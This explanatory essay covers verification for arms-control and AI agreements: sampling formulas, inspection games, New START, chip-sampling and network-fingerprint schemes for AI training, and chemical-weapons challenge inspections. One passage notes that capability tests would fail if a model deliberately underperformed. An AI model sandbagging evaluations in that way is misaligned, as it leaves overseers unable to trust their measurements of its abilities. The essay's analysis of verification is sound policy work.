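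A government that plans for the worst case would have rejected both three inspections and seven, because with either number inspectors could miss the one test that mattered. Panda and McKeon warn against such planning. They acknowledge that governments find it hard to dismiss worst cases when the stakes are high, and that American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. But uncertainty about a rival's capabilities can also lead a government to make harmful choices, and even imperfect verification can reduce that uncertainty.

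A government can follow this advice and still assume that the inspected party may lie. Engineers designing a seal should assume that someone will attack it. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty should compare the violations it might miss with what its rival could do without one.

### False alarms and follow-up inspections

Inspectors can also raise the alarm about a party that has complied. Suppose they test 2,000 sites, 100 (5%) of which are in violation. The test detects 90% of violations and gives a false alarm at 5% of compliant sites. It will raise 90 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so an alarm will be right only about 49% of the time. Even a low error rate produces this many false alarms because compliant sites outnumber violating ones by 19 to one. If only 1% of the sites were in violation, an alarm would be right about 15% of the time.

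Inspectors should therefore look again after an alarm before they accuse anyone. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first, it will confirm 81 of the 90 real violations and clear all but about five of the false alarms. An alarm confirmed by the second test will be correct about 94% of the time. But the second test will miss nine of the real violations, which reduces the overall chance of detection from 90% to 81%.

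A treaty that allowed seven follow-up inspections a year could not deal with 185 alarms, so inspectors would first have to sort them by other means, such as asking for an explanation or studying satellite images. The IAEA generally sets a low false-alarm rate, such as 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate. At that rate, about 83% of alarms in the example would be correct if detection stayed at 90%. But with the same instruments, a stricter alarm threshold usually means missing more violations.

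A second check helps less if it repeats the first one's mistake. In 1987 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the size of underground nuclear tests. American analysts had estimated the size of Soviet explosions from their seismic waves, correcting for the different geology of the two countries' test sites. According to Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing that year, the correction was much too small, which made the Soviet tests look larger than they were.

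More seismic readings would have repeated the error. In 1988 American scientists used a different technique to measure an explosion at the Soviet test site, and in 1990 President George H. W. Bush withdrew the accusation. Politics had also played a part. Six government bodies had split evenly on the evidence before Reagan broke the tie, and Hafemeister believes that the accusation served to reduce pressure for a complete test ban.

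### What follows detection

Fred Iklé argued in *After Detection* (1961) that detection deters cheating only if a response follows. A government that expects nothing worse than a protest may cheat even if it is sure to be caught. If the chance of detection is 90% but the chance of a response to it is only 10%, a government that cheats has a 9% chance of being punished.

In meetings from 2013 onwards, the United States raised its concerns about a Russian cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, but it made little progress because Russia denied the violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). By 2018, the press had reported that Russia had begun to deploy the missile.

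The Mershon paper is more hopeful about responses to violations. It suggests that the United States could ask for an explanation, demand that the Soviet Union correct the problem, or threaten to break the same limit. The Americans would not need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and an evasive answer would help them judge Soviet intentions. These limited steps may be more believable to a cheat than a threat to abandon the whole treaty. But a threat to break the same limit has little effect if the injured state does not want the banned weapon or would need years to build it.

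Detection can be useful even when punishment is doubtful. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker points out that weak verification gives states a reason to cheat first, because they fear that others will. Good verification can reassure a state that would prefer to comply. Iklé's argument is strongest when a government wants to cheat whatever its rivals do.

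The War on the Rocks article proposes that the parties to an AI agreement decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be. This could shorten the argument about how to respond, though a party could still deny the facts, as Russia did.

### A significant violation in AI

An AI agreement would need its own version of the significant quantity. War on the Rocks considers a deal in which the United States and China must declare any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute. An undeclared run above that threshold would be an obvious candidate for a significant violation. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so if the threshold stayed fixed, the capability a country could reach without declaring a run would grow each year.

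Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, a training run at one-eighth of the compute limit could produce a model that once required the full limit, and nobody would have to declare it. The IAEA can keep its figure of eight kilograms of plutonium because the amount needed for a bomb does not shrink nearly that fast.

Greater efficiency would also make gaps in the inspectors' knowledge more dangerous. If inspectors could not account for 5% of a country's chip time, then at the same rate of improvement, that 5% could do in a little over four years what all the country's chips could do at the start.

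Baker suggests lowering the compute limit as training becomes more efficient, so that it continues to cover high-risk development. This would bring more data centres under the agreement, including smaller ones, and more compliant sites could then set off false alarms. The parties could instead define a violation by what a model can do. One of Baker's examples is a rule that training must stop when a model reaches a certain score on a test of offensive cyber capabilities. Inspectors would then have to test the model, which could expose more secrets than measuring compute and would be unreliable if the model deliberately underperformed.

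Detecting a violation in time may be even harder. Once a training run ends, a state can copy the model's weights and hide them, so inspectors who discover the run a month later cannot take the model away. Verification would meet Nitze's test only if inspectors found the run while it was under way or the other side could catch up quickly.

War on the Rocks considers its agreement plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a rival could match the hidden model within months, even late detection would be useful. But if a short lead could become permanent, a single missed run would be a significant violation, and a 90% chance of detection would leave a 10% chance of the outcome the agreement was meant to prevent.

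## How many inspections does it take to catch or deter a cheat?

Inspectors rarely have time to check everything, so they check a random sample. They can work out how many items to include once the parties have agreed which violation matters and what chance of missing it they can accept.

### The sampling rule

Suppose a state has declared N items, such as sealed casks of nuclear fuel, and has falsified d of them. Inspectors pick n items at random. Each falsified item has a chance of n/N of landing in the sample, so it escapes with probability 1 − n/N. All d of them escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspectors will accept a probability β of missing every falsified item, they can set this expression equal to β and solve for n:

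n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

The rule is approximate because one falsified item's escape slightly affects the others' chances of escaping. If one escapes, the sample must come from the remaining N − 1 items, so each of the other falsified items is slightly more likely to be checked. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives the exact formula. The approximation never gives too few checks, and in the examples below it gives at most one too many.

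The table shows the results for 1,000 items when inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing everything.

| Falsified items | Checks by the rule | Exact number of checks | Chance of detection with only 23 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 22 | 91% |
| 10 | 206 | 205 | 21% |
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 2.3% |

Inspectors can catch a large fraud with very little work, but they have to check almost everything to catch a cheat who needs only one item. Nuclear safeguards come close to this worst case at the spent reactor fuel stores that Avenhaus and Krieger describe, which hold 80 to 190 sealed casks with 19 fuel elements in each. One element contains about eight kilograms of plutonium, which is the IAEA's significant quantity, so a state would have to break only one seal to get that much. In a store with 100 casks, a 90% chance of detection requires 90 checks. At five minutes a seal, that takes seven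 and a half hours, but a one-day visit may leave only two or three hours for checking seals. Inspectors could then check only 24 to 36 seals, for a 24% to 36% chance of finding the broken one.

Inspectors can visit less often if they check more on each visit. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a store of 100 sealed casks, with three possible dates for visits during the year and a complete check at the end. They assume that the state times a theft to stay hidden as long as possible. To find a seal broken in a theft within six months on average, inspectors could check 84 seals on one visit, 50 on each of two visits or 46 on each of three. The single visit needs the fewest checks in total, but it would take seven hours. The IAEA does not plan its visits this way, because international agreement fixes how often they take place.

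The sampling rule assumes that inspectors choose items at random, that the inspected party doesn't learn which ones in time to repair them, and that a check always detects a falsified item. If a check detects a falsified item only half the time, inspectors need about twice as many checks, so with ten falsified items they need 412 instead of 206. If only one item is falsified, they have a 50% chance of finding it even if they check all 1,000.

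### Sampling digital records

In the table, 23 checks are enough because one item in ten is false. The same number would be enough for 10,000 items if 1,000 were false, since the required sample depends mainly on the share of items that are false. This makes sampling attractive for computer records, which can number in the billions.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a proposed system of network taps that would record all the data entering and leaving an AI data centre. The inspector would receive only hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data behind them. The inspector could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance (1 −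 0.999^3,200) of finding at least one false record, whatever the total number of records.

Fingerprints also make it less important to assume that the operator has no advance warning. The operator fixes every record before the inspector chooses, so learning the choice early doesn't let the operator substitute a better record.

But 0.1% of a billion records is a million false ones. If a cheat needs to falsify only 1,000 of the billion, the same 3,200 checks would have a 0.3% chance of catching him. To raise that chance to 90%, the inspector would need about 2.3 million checks.

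### When cheating stops paying

Inspectors may not need a high chance of catching a cheat if a lower one is enough to deter cheating. Let b be what the inspected party gains from undetected cheating and c what it loses if inspectors catch it, both compared with complying. Inspectors come with probability p, and an inspection detects the violation with probability q. The cheat then loses c with probability pq and gains b the rest of the time. Cheating does not pay on average if (1 − pq)b − pqc is zero or less, which is the same as

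pq ≥ b/(b + c)

Suppose a company would save $1 million by leaving something out of its declaration but would lose $9 million if inspectors found out. It can expect no gain from the omission if its chance of being caught is at least 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If an inspection finds such omissions 80% of the time, inspecting with a probability of 12.5%, or about one year in eight, is enough.

If a government values a secret weapon at nine times what sanctions would cost it, the threshold rises to 90%. Inspectors with the same 80% success rate would fall short even with an inspection every year. Two independent inspections a year would be enough, because together they would detect the violation 96% of the time. To deter the government with only one a year, the other states would have to make the sanctions two and a quarter times as costly.

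Both examples assume that detection always brings the penalty, an assumption Iklé warned against. If only one detection in ten brings the penalty, and the company otherwise keeps its gain, it will comply only if inspectors are certain to catch it cheating.

Deterring a cheat can take far fewer checks than detecting one with near certainty. Suppose that each of 1,000 items is worth one unit to a party that falsifies it undetected, and that if any falsified item is discovered, the party loses all its gains and another 90 units. Eleven random checks are then enough to make cheating unprofitable on any scale. A party that falsifies one item has only a 1.1% chance of being detected but gains little, and the chance rises to 69% if it falsifies 100. This result assumes that gains grow in proportion to the number of falsified items, so it doesn't apply to the fuel casks, where a single cask may hold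 enough material for a bomb.

The values of b and c are hard to estimate. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that only their ratio matters, but that analysts can often estimate such values only very roughly or not at all. They recount a dispute at the IAEA over using one technical standard for states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett remarked that the administrators wanted "a technical solution of a political problem". Deterrence also depends on the cheat's own estimates, and a leader who thinks the inspectors are incompetent may cheat even when the true odds of getting away with it are poor.

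### A cheat who can count visits

On-site inspections also have the weakness that the inspected party can see when inspectors come and how many visits they have left. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher 1962), written at RAND, an American research institute, studies this problem for an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods or events, such as tremors of uncertain cause under a nuclear test ban.

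The smallest version of the game has two periods and one inspection, and the inspected party can cheat at most once. It gains 1 if it cheats in the period without an inspection, loses 1 if it cheats in the period with one, and gets 0 if it never cheats. The table shows the results.

| | Cheats in period 1 | Waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector comes in period 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector saves the visit | +1 | 0 |

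A cheat who waits gets 1 if the inspector has already used the visit, because cheating in the second period is then safe. If the inspector has saved the visit, the cheat knows it will come in the second period, and so complies and gets 0.

If the inspector comes in the first period with probability p, cheating at once yields −p + (1 − p), or 1 − 2p, on average, and waiting yields p. Raising p therefore makes waiting more attractive and cheating at once less so. The cheat's best result is lowest when the two are equal, so 1 − 2p = p and p is one third. The inspector holds the visit back two times out of three because the final period is protected only if the visit is still available.

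Even then the cheat gains one third on average. A heavier penalty reduces the gain but never removes it. If the penalty is k times the reward, both the best probability and the cheat's average gain are 1/(2 + k), so with a penalty eight times the reward, each is one tenth. Avenhaus and Krieger confirm that an inspector in Dresher's game has no strategy that deters cheating completely.

The cheat has this advantage because it can see whether the inspector has come. If it had to choose its period in advance, the inspector could pick either period with equal probability and reduce the cheat's average gain to zero. Visits to a missile base are hard to hide, but a treaty could avoid a fixed quota. If a coin toss decided in each period whether the inspector came, there would still be one visit per two periods on average, and the cheat could never know that the last visit was over. Von Stengel (2014),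 in *Recursive Inspection Games*, suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections, with a public randomising device, though the inspected state would have to accept more visits in some years than in others.

Von Stengel also extended Dresher's game to a cheat who may break the rules several times, for example by stealing nuclear material in stages until he has enough for a bomb. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the best inspection probabilities are the same whatever has happened before. This matters because inspectors often don't know whether an earlier theft succeeded. With three periods, one inspection and a penalty equal to the reward, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability one quarter and, if he hasn't yet used the inspection, in the second with probability one third.

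### Announcing the odds

Inspectors can do better by announcing the probabilities of inspection than by keeping their whole plan secret, as long as they keep the outcome of each random draw secret until the inspection. The mathematician Michael Maschler showed this for a version of Dresher's game, and von Stengel extended the result.

In these versions, a violation harms the inspector even when it is caught, because it shows that the treaty has failed to prevent cheating. If a detected violation harms the inspector half as much as an undetected one, then in the game with two periods, one visit and no announcement, the cheat breaks the rules in the first period two times out of three. The inspector's average loss is then two thirds of the loss from an undetected violation.

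Now suppose the inspector announces a one-third chance of a visit in the first period and decides with a roulette wheel that both sides can check. The cheat gains as much from waiting as from cheating at once, and the inspector could make waiting the better choice by raising the chance very slightly. The cheat therefore waits, and cheats in the second period only if the inspector came in the first. The inspector's average loss falls to one third, although the cheat does no worse than before.

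Random inspection works only if the inspector has to follow the result of the draw. An inspector who was free to ignore it and expected the cheat to comply in the first period would save the visit for later, and a cheat who foresaw this would break the rules in that period. A verifiable draw also protects the inspected party from an inspector who times a visit to embarrass it and then claims the timing was random.

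### Surprise under New START

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, put unpredictable selection into practice. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each side declared its weapons and could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Up to ten could be at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, and up to eight at other places, such as storage sites and test ranges.

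The inspecting side gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, but the team named the base only after it had arrived in the country. The host then had to stop moving treaty-limited items out of that base. At a missile base, the host stated how many warheads each missile carried before the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host therefore had to commit to a warhead count for every missile without knowing which count the inspectors would check, much as an operator does by handing over digital fingerprints.

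The quotas were still small. If one missile in ten had carried an extra warhead, a year's ten inspections of randomly chosen missiles would have had a 65% chance of finding one. If only one in a hundred had, the chance would have been just under 10%. The chances were lower in years when some of the ten visits went to bomber bases. But a handful of extra warheads would have made little military difference. To gain a significant advantage, a state would have had to alter many missiles and keep them altered from one year's quota to the next, so knowing when the other side had used up its visits was less useful.

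Baker found no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty, New START and its predecessor START. This is encouraging, although a violation that nobody noticed would not be on record.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. By then, neither side had been able to send inspectors to count the warheads on the other's missiles for almost six years.

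### Sampling AI chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a similar system for the specialised chips that train AI models. Training a large model occupies many chips for weeks or months, and inspectors would need to find only one of those chips.

Each chip's firmware (its built-in software) would occasionally save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory and record a fingerprint of it. This would happen at random moments, because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless data just beforehand. Inspectors would later choose chips at random from the owner's stock, check the serial numbers to confirm that these were the right chips and had not been resold, look for signs of tampering, and read the fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the owner would have to provide a record of the training run that produced it, in a form that kept the data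 and the model secret.

The sampling rule gives the number of chips inspectors must examine. In one of Shavit's examples, a training run of about 10^25 operations would occupy 314 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year, or about 0.3% of a stock of 100,000. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. To have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year. A run more than ten times as large would require only 60. The owner could not gain much by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors would have more months to sample them.

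Shavit also estimated the work of monitoring the whole world, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to catch a run of 10^25 operations. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had active in 2021. If there were ten times as many chips of the same speed, a hidden run of that size would use a tenth as large a share of them, and inspectors would need to check ten times as many. If the parties cared only about runs a hundred times larger, inspectors would need to check about a hundredth as many chips as in the original estimate.

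A copy saved early in a forbidden run looks the same as one from a permitted run that stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit therefore promises the stated chance of detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit, though the parties could halve the limit to compensate.

Baker relied on this proposal when considering how states might verify AI treaties. Later schemes work similarly. The operator first commits to records, and the inspector then tests a random selection of them. Cankaya and colleagues do this with network traffic instead of the contents of chip memory.

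### Items missing from the list

Several companies could evade the chip inspections by each contributing a few chips to a shared run. Shavit proposed treating all their chips as one stock and sampling from the whole. That works only if the inspector knows about all the chips. By 2023, hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use. Many lacked the necessary security features, and some were in places that governments might not be able to trace. Shavit also expected that some chips would have to be exempt at first, because inspectors had no reliable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

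Dresher warned in 1962 that a cheat might tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their sample. Shavit proposes that countries that make AI chips track each new chip from the factory onwards. Without this tracking, a state could declare 100,000 chips and hide another 5,000 at an undeclared site. Inspectors could then examine every declared chip and still miss a training run on the hidden 5,000.

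## How can inspectors reach a site that was never declared?

To reach an undeclared site, inspectors need evidence of where to look and a legal right to go there. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, gives inspectors one of the strongest such rights.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit the chemical sites that members have declared. A member that suspects another of cheating may also request a challenge inspection of any place under the other's control, declared or not. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention establishes this right, and Part X of its Verification Annex sets out the procedure. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces these texts as *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

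### The request and the vote

The accusing state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and to the Executive Council, the 41 member states that oversee the organisation. The request must name the country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. The accusing state can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive. The OPCW's staff cannot open an investigation themselves (OPCW, 2025), so a government has to make the accusation.

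The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention, and only if three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) agree. The requesting state and the state to be inspected may not take part in the decision. Preparations continue while the council deliberates.

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries worked through an imaginary case. The experts thought the council was very unlikely to block an inspection, because every absent or undecided member in effect supports it. They also noted that the accuser needs only a "concern" about compliance and does not have to meet any standard of proof.

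### Up to five days at the gate

The table gives the deadlines for an undeclared site, counted from the team's arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport.

| Deadline | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The inspected state has received the request and the site's location |
| 12 hours after | The inspected state has begun to record vehicles leaving the site |
| 24 hours after | The inspected state has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
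| 36 hours after | The inspectors have reached the perimeter and can watch the exits themselves |
| 108 hours after | The inspectors have access inside the perimeter |

Most of the delay comes from bargaining over the perimeter. The inspected state can propose an alternative perimeter, but it must enclose the whole area the accuser named. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the location, the inspected state's perimeter is used. A guilty state may want a wide perimeter because it keeps inspectors away from sensitive buildings during the wait and gives them more ground to search afterwards. Inspectors get into declared sites much faster. They must reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and at most types of declared site they can go in after a briefing of up to three hours.

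A state can keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for up to five days, including the 12 hours' notice. While they wait, the inspectors may work in a 50-metre-wide band around the perimeter, where they can take air, soil and waste-water samples. They may also inspect vehicles leaving the site, with some limits, but they may not search people or private cars. During one trial inspection at a chemical plant, the shift changed and dozens of vehicles left at once. The inspectors concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums, so they could have missed an employee driving home with incriminating documents.

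The inspected state monitors the site's exits itself until the inspectors reach the perimeter. According to Tucker, the OPCW regarded this procedure as "utterly lacking in credibility". Five days is plenty of time to remove papers and perhaps some shells, but it would be much harder to dismantle a production line and clean every trace of nerve agent from the pipes and drains.

Once inside, the inspectors have 84 consecutive hours unless the inspected state agrees to an extension. The OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site in that time. The team needs four to six hours to set up its laboratory, and it should take its samples in the first 36 hours to have the results before it leaves.

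An uncooperative host can waste time without breaking the rules. Checking every piece of the team's equipment at the point of entry could take another four to six hours. Smithson's *Still Rudderless* describes an early routine inspection in the United States where the inspectors had brought the wrong electrical adapter. American officials refused to lend them one or let them buy one at a nearby shop, because it would not have been approved inspection equipment.

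The inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office and a final one within 30 days of the inspection. They report the facts and assess how much access and cooperation they received. The Executive Council then considers whether the inspected state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If so, the council considers whether the accuser should pay part of the cost.

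### How managed access works

Inspectors looking for chemical weapons may need to enter a building that contains unrelated secrets. Under managed access, the inspected state may protect those secrets but must help resolve the inspectors' suspicion in another way.

Suppose inspectors suspect that a military laboratory is making nerve agent, but the government says the lab develops missile guidance systems. Before letting the inspectors in, the staff may remove sensitive papers, log off the computers and cover the guidance equipment. The staff may also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether chemicals listed in the convention, or their breakdown products, are present. If the building has 15 rooms, the government may offer access to five that the inspectors choose at random.

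Under the sampling rule, inspectors who choose five of 15 rooms at random may miss evidence of nerve-agent work. If three rooms contain such evidence, the inspectors have a 74% chance of choosing at least one of them. If only one room does, the chance is 33%. In the workshop's imaginary case, inspectors were also offered five rooms out of 15, and some of the experts thought this unsuitable for a laboratory. Random selection works best for rooms or buildings that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Several experts wanted the inspectors to walk through the whole laboratory with the doors open before choosing five rooms to examine closely.

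The inspectors may still have doubts about a covered object, such as one large enough to be a chemical reactor. The inspected state does not have to uncover it completely, but it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that the object has nothing to do with the suspected violation. The state could lift part of the cover or let one inspector look behind it. Part X also bars the state from invoking its right to protect secrets in order to conceal a violation.

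What counts as a reasonable effort is open to argument, and inspectors cannot force their way in. But they can report that the government offered no convincing alternative, which gives other governments grounds to draw an adverse inference, as Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do.

Restrictions on chemical analysis can hide a violation. The OPCW's instruments use "blinding" software to protect commercial and military secrets. On the strictest setting, inspectors see only whether a sample contains any chemical on the convention's most tightly controlled list. They cannot see which chemical it is, or even tell whether the machine is working properly. A state that cheated with a new agent on none of the lists would pass. The workshop summary recommends that inspectors instead offer to do all their analysis in front of the inspected state's officials.

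British officials ran trial inspections at their own government's sites and concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. The trials are good evidence that an honest government can cooperate while protecting its secrets, but weaker evidence about a dishonest one, because it would ask for the same covers and locked rooms.

### Washington's retreat from "anytime, anywhere"

Managed access was a retreat from an earlier American demand. In 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that called for challenge inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. Smithson says the proposal shocked other governments. The United States and the Soviet Union had not yet carried out even routine inspections on each other's territory.

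The slogan "anywhere, any time" may have overstated what Washington wanted. According to an article on a U.S. Army website, the 1984 draft referred to unimpeded access to government-controlled places, and the United States had consistently opposed an overly intrusive system. A rule limited to government-controlled places would have covered almost all Soviet industry but left out many private American factories.

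After the Soviet Union accepted the principle of mandatory challenge inspections in 1987, American officials had to take seriously the prospect of foreign inspectors at their own secret sites. In July 1991 the United States proposed barring inspections at some sites and limiting access at others. American officials feared that other countries would use the search for chemical weapons as a pretext to visit plants and laboratories working on stealth aircraft, according to *U.S. Eases Treaty Demand for Open and Immediate Chemical Arms Inspections*, a Deseret News article relaying a New York Times report. Britain, Japan and Australia co-sponsored the American proposal for managed access, which allowed up to six and a half days of negotiation.

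The final convention is stricter than that proposal. It exempts no site entirely, and the inspected state must give access within four and a half days of the team's arrival. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed the treaty, counted the retreat from "any time, anywhere" among the American concessions that sped up the negotiations.

The United States remained worried about inspections after the negotiations ended. Its 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president deny an inspection that may threaten national security, a right the convention does not give members. Smithson described the law as "spiked with treaty-weakening exemptions". A government that demands unlimited access to its rivals has to offer the same access in return, and the United States was unwilling to do so.

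### Other routes to undeclared places

Other agreements make different trade-offs between speed, intrusiveness and the inspected state's consent. The table compares six procedures.

| Procedure | Who triggers it | Notice or delay | Can the state refuse? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection | Any member, unless 31 of 41 council members object | 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 hours before entry | No, but it can limit access | None requested by July 2025 |
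| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA, after consulting the state | As soon as possible after consultation | Access to extra places needs its agreement, but the IAEA's board can demand urgent action | Romania invited one in 1992; North Korea refused one in 1993 |
| IAEA complementary access | The IAEA, in states with an Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or two hours or less for a building at a site that inspectors are already visiting | No general right; it can limit access, and in some cases offer a nearby place or other means | Routine |
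| Challenge inspection under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Any member, within quotas | At least 36 hours before arrival | Yes, but it must give reasonable assurance that the area holds no weapons limited by the treaty | Used; Russia suspended participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023 |
| On-site inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Any member, if 30 of 51 council members approve | The team arrives within six days of the request | No, but it can limit access | None, because the treaty is not in force |
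| Access under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal | The IAEA; an eight-member commission settled disputes by at least five votes | Up to 24 days: 14 for talks, seven for the commission and three for Iran to comply | Not after the commission's decision | No known use of the full dispute procedure |

The voting rules matter as much as the notice periods. Opponents need 31 votes to stop an inspection under the chemical convention, while supporters need 30 votes to start one under the test-ban treaty, so 22 members could block a test-ban inspection by staying away. The test-ban rule would make it much easier for an accused state with many friends to escape inspection, which is also why an innocent state that expects harassment from its rivals would prefer it.

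The Iran deal's negotiators set the commission's threshold at five votes so that the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could together outvote Iran, Russia and China. When the United States left the deal in 2018, the other four were one vote short. The 24-day limit also gave Iran enough time to move documents or small equipment, although removing every trace of uranium from a building is harder.

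The IAEA uses complementary access far more than special inspections because complementary access is a normal part of safeguards, so the IAEA can ask to visit a place without publicly accusing the state of cheating. States accept it by signing an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement the IAEA introduced in 1997 to help it look for undeclared nuclear activities. The notice period is short, but a state can still delay the visit. In January 2020 the IAEA asked for access to two undeclared places in Iran, and Iran did not let inspectors in until late that summer.

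Members of the European treaty used challenge inspections even though the inspected state had an explicit right to refuse them. Quotas made the inspections a normal part of military relations, so requesting one did not cause a diplomatic crisis. The chemical convention gives members a stronger legal right to challenge inspections, but governments have found it too drastic to use.

### A right that nobody has used

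The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) confirmed that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, or an investigation of alleged use, the related procedure for chemical attacks that may already have happened.

Governments have accused others of breaking the Chemical Weapons Convention without requesting a challenge inspection. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran, but it had never requested an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria after a chemical attack. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, Al-Bab's *Syria faces chemical weapons deadline* (2020) raised the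 possibility of a challenge inspection in Russia, but no government requested one.

In November 2026 the British government accused Russia of using riot control agents as weapons in Ukraine, in breach of the convention. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, describing this as "the necessary next step".

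### Why governments hold back

Governments can often get some of the facts more easily by asking the accused state to explain itself, which it must do within ten days. The OPCW has also sent special missions to Britain, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Syria to deal with the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals. A country that has been attacked can invite experts to take samples on its own territory. Such a mission can show what poisoned someone in Germany, but it may not show whether a laboratory in Russia made the poison. Only a challenge inspection gives other states a right to demand access to that laboratory.

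A government may also fear that the inspectors will find nothing. The experts at Tucker's workshop expected a guilty state to keep inspectors out of any building that contained obvious proof, because obstruction would do it less political damage than being caught with chemical shells. They thought the inspectors could expect to find suspicious inconsistencies at most. The accused state could then present the lack of proof as a sign of innocence, and its accuser would look foolish. The experts recommended that accusers explain in advance that the inspection is meant to clarify a concern, and that finding no proof would not clear the accused.

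The accuser must also protect its intelligence sources. It need not reveal them, but anything it tells the Executive Council goes to dozens of governments and may leak. If it says too little, the inspectors won't know which building to search. The accuser can reduce this problem by using public information in the request and having its observer give the inspectors the more sensitive details. The inspected state may refuse the observer, but the inspectors must record the refusal in their final report. In one British trial, the inspected side confined an overzealous observer to a small room, and he called a press conference to complain.

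Fear of retaliation probably matters most to states with many military secrets. If the United States requested an inspection in Russia, Russia could request one at an American weapons laboratory, and blocking it would take 31 council votes. Smaller countries with few secrets have less to lose from retaliation, but they have never made a request. They rarely have the intelligence needed to name a suspicious building, and they may depend on the goodwill of the state they would be accusing.

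These explanations reinforce one another. A government with excellent evidence might accept the risk of retaliation but may be unable to share that evidence, while a government with weak evidence runs a greater risk of an inconclusive result. The long period without a request has also made a first request politically harder. As early as 2002, the experts said challenge inspections could no longer be called a normal part of the convention.

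### Does an unused right still deter?

Inspections may deter cheating even if none has ever happened, because a cheat has to plan for one. Any other member could request an inspection, and a few friendly governments could not stop it. A state that wants to keep a secret chemical weapons plant must therefore be able to clean it up in about five days, or be prepared to obstruct the inspectors and explain why. That makes large plants and permanent stockpiles less attractive. The lack of requests could partly be a sign of success, if the threat of inspection has dissuaded some governments from building secret plants.

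Suppose a leader believes there is a 2% chance that anyone will request an inspection of a secret plant, and a 50% chance that the inspectors would then find proof. His chance of being caught is then 1%. By the deterrence formula, he gains on average by cheating unless the penalty is at least 99 times the gain. Every accusation that ends without an inspection request gives him a reason to lower his 2% estimate. If he can refuse access and suffer only criticism, the 50% estimate is also too high.

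Practical weaknesses make the threat of a challenge inspection less believable. By the end of May 2025, 51 OPCW members had not named points of entry for inspection teams, 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies for inspectors, and 20 had provided no usable information about visas. The OPCW still trains inspectors for challenge inspections and has set up an office for special missions. But TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reported that members had failed to pay about 20 million euros, a quarter of the year's budget, and that the Director-General had asked every division to pause operational activities. TASS is a Russian state news agency, but it attributed the figures to her opening speech at the OPCW's annual conference.

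The right probably still discourages some governments from building a large, fixed plant that a rival's intelligence service might find. It can do little against a small stock of poison that an employee can move in a car, and it deters less each time nobody follows up a serious accusation.

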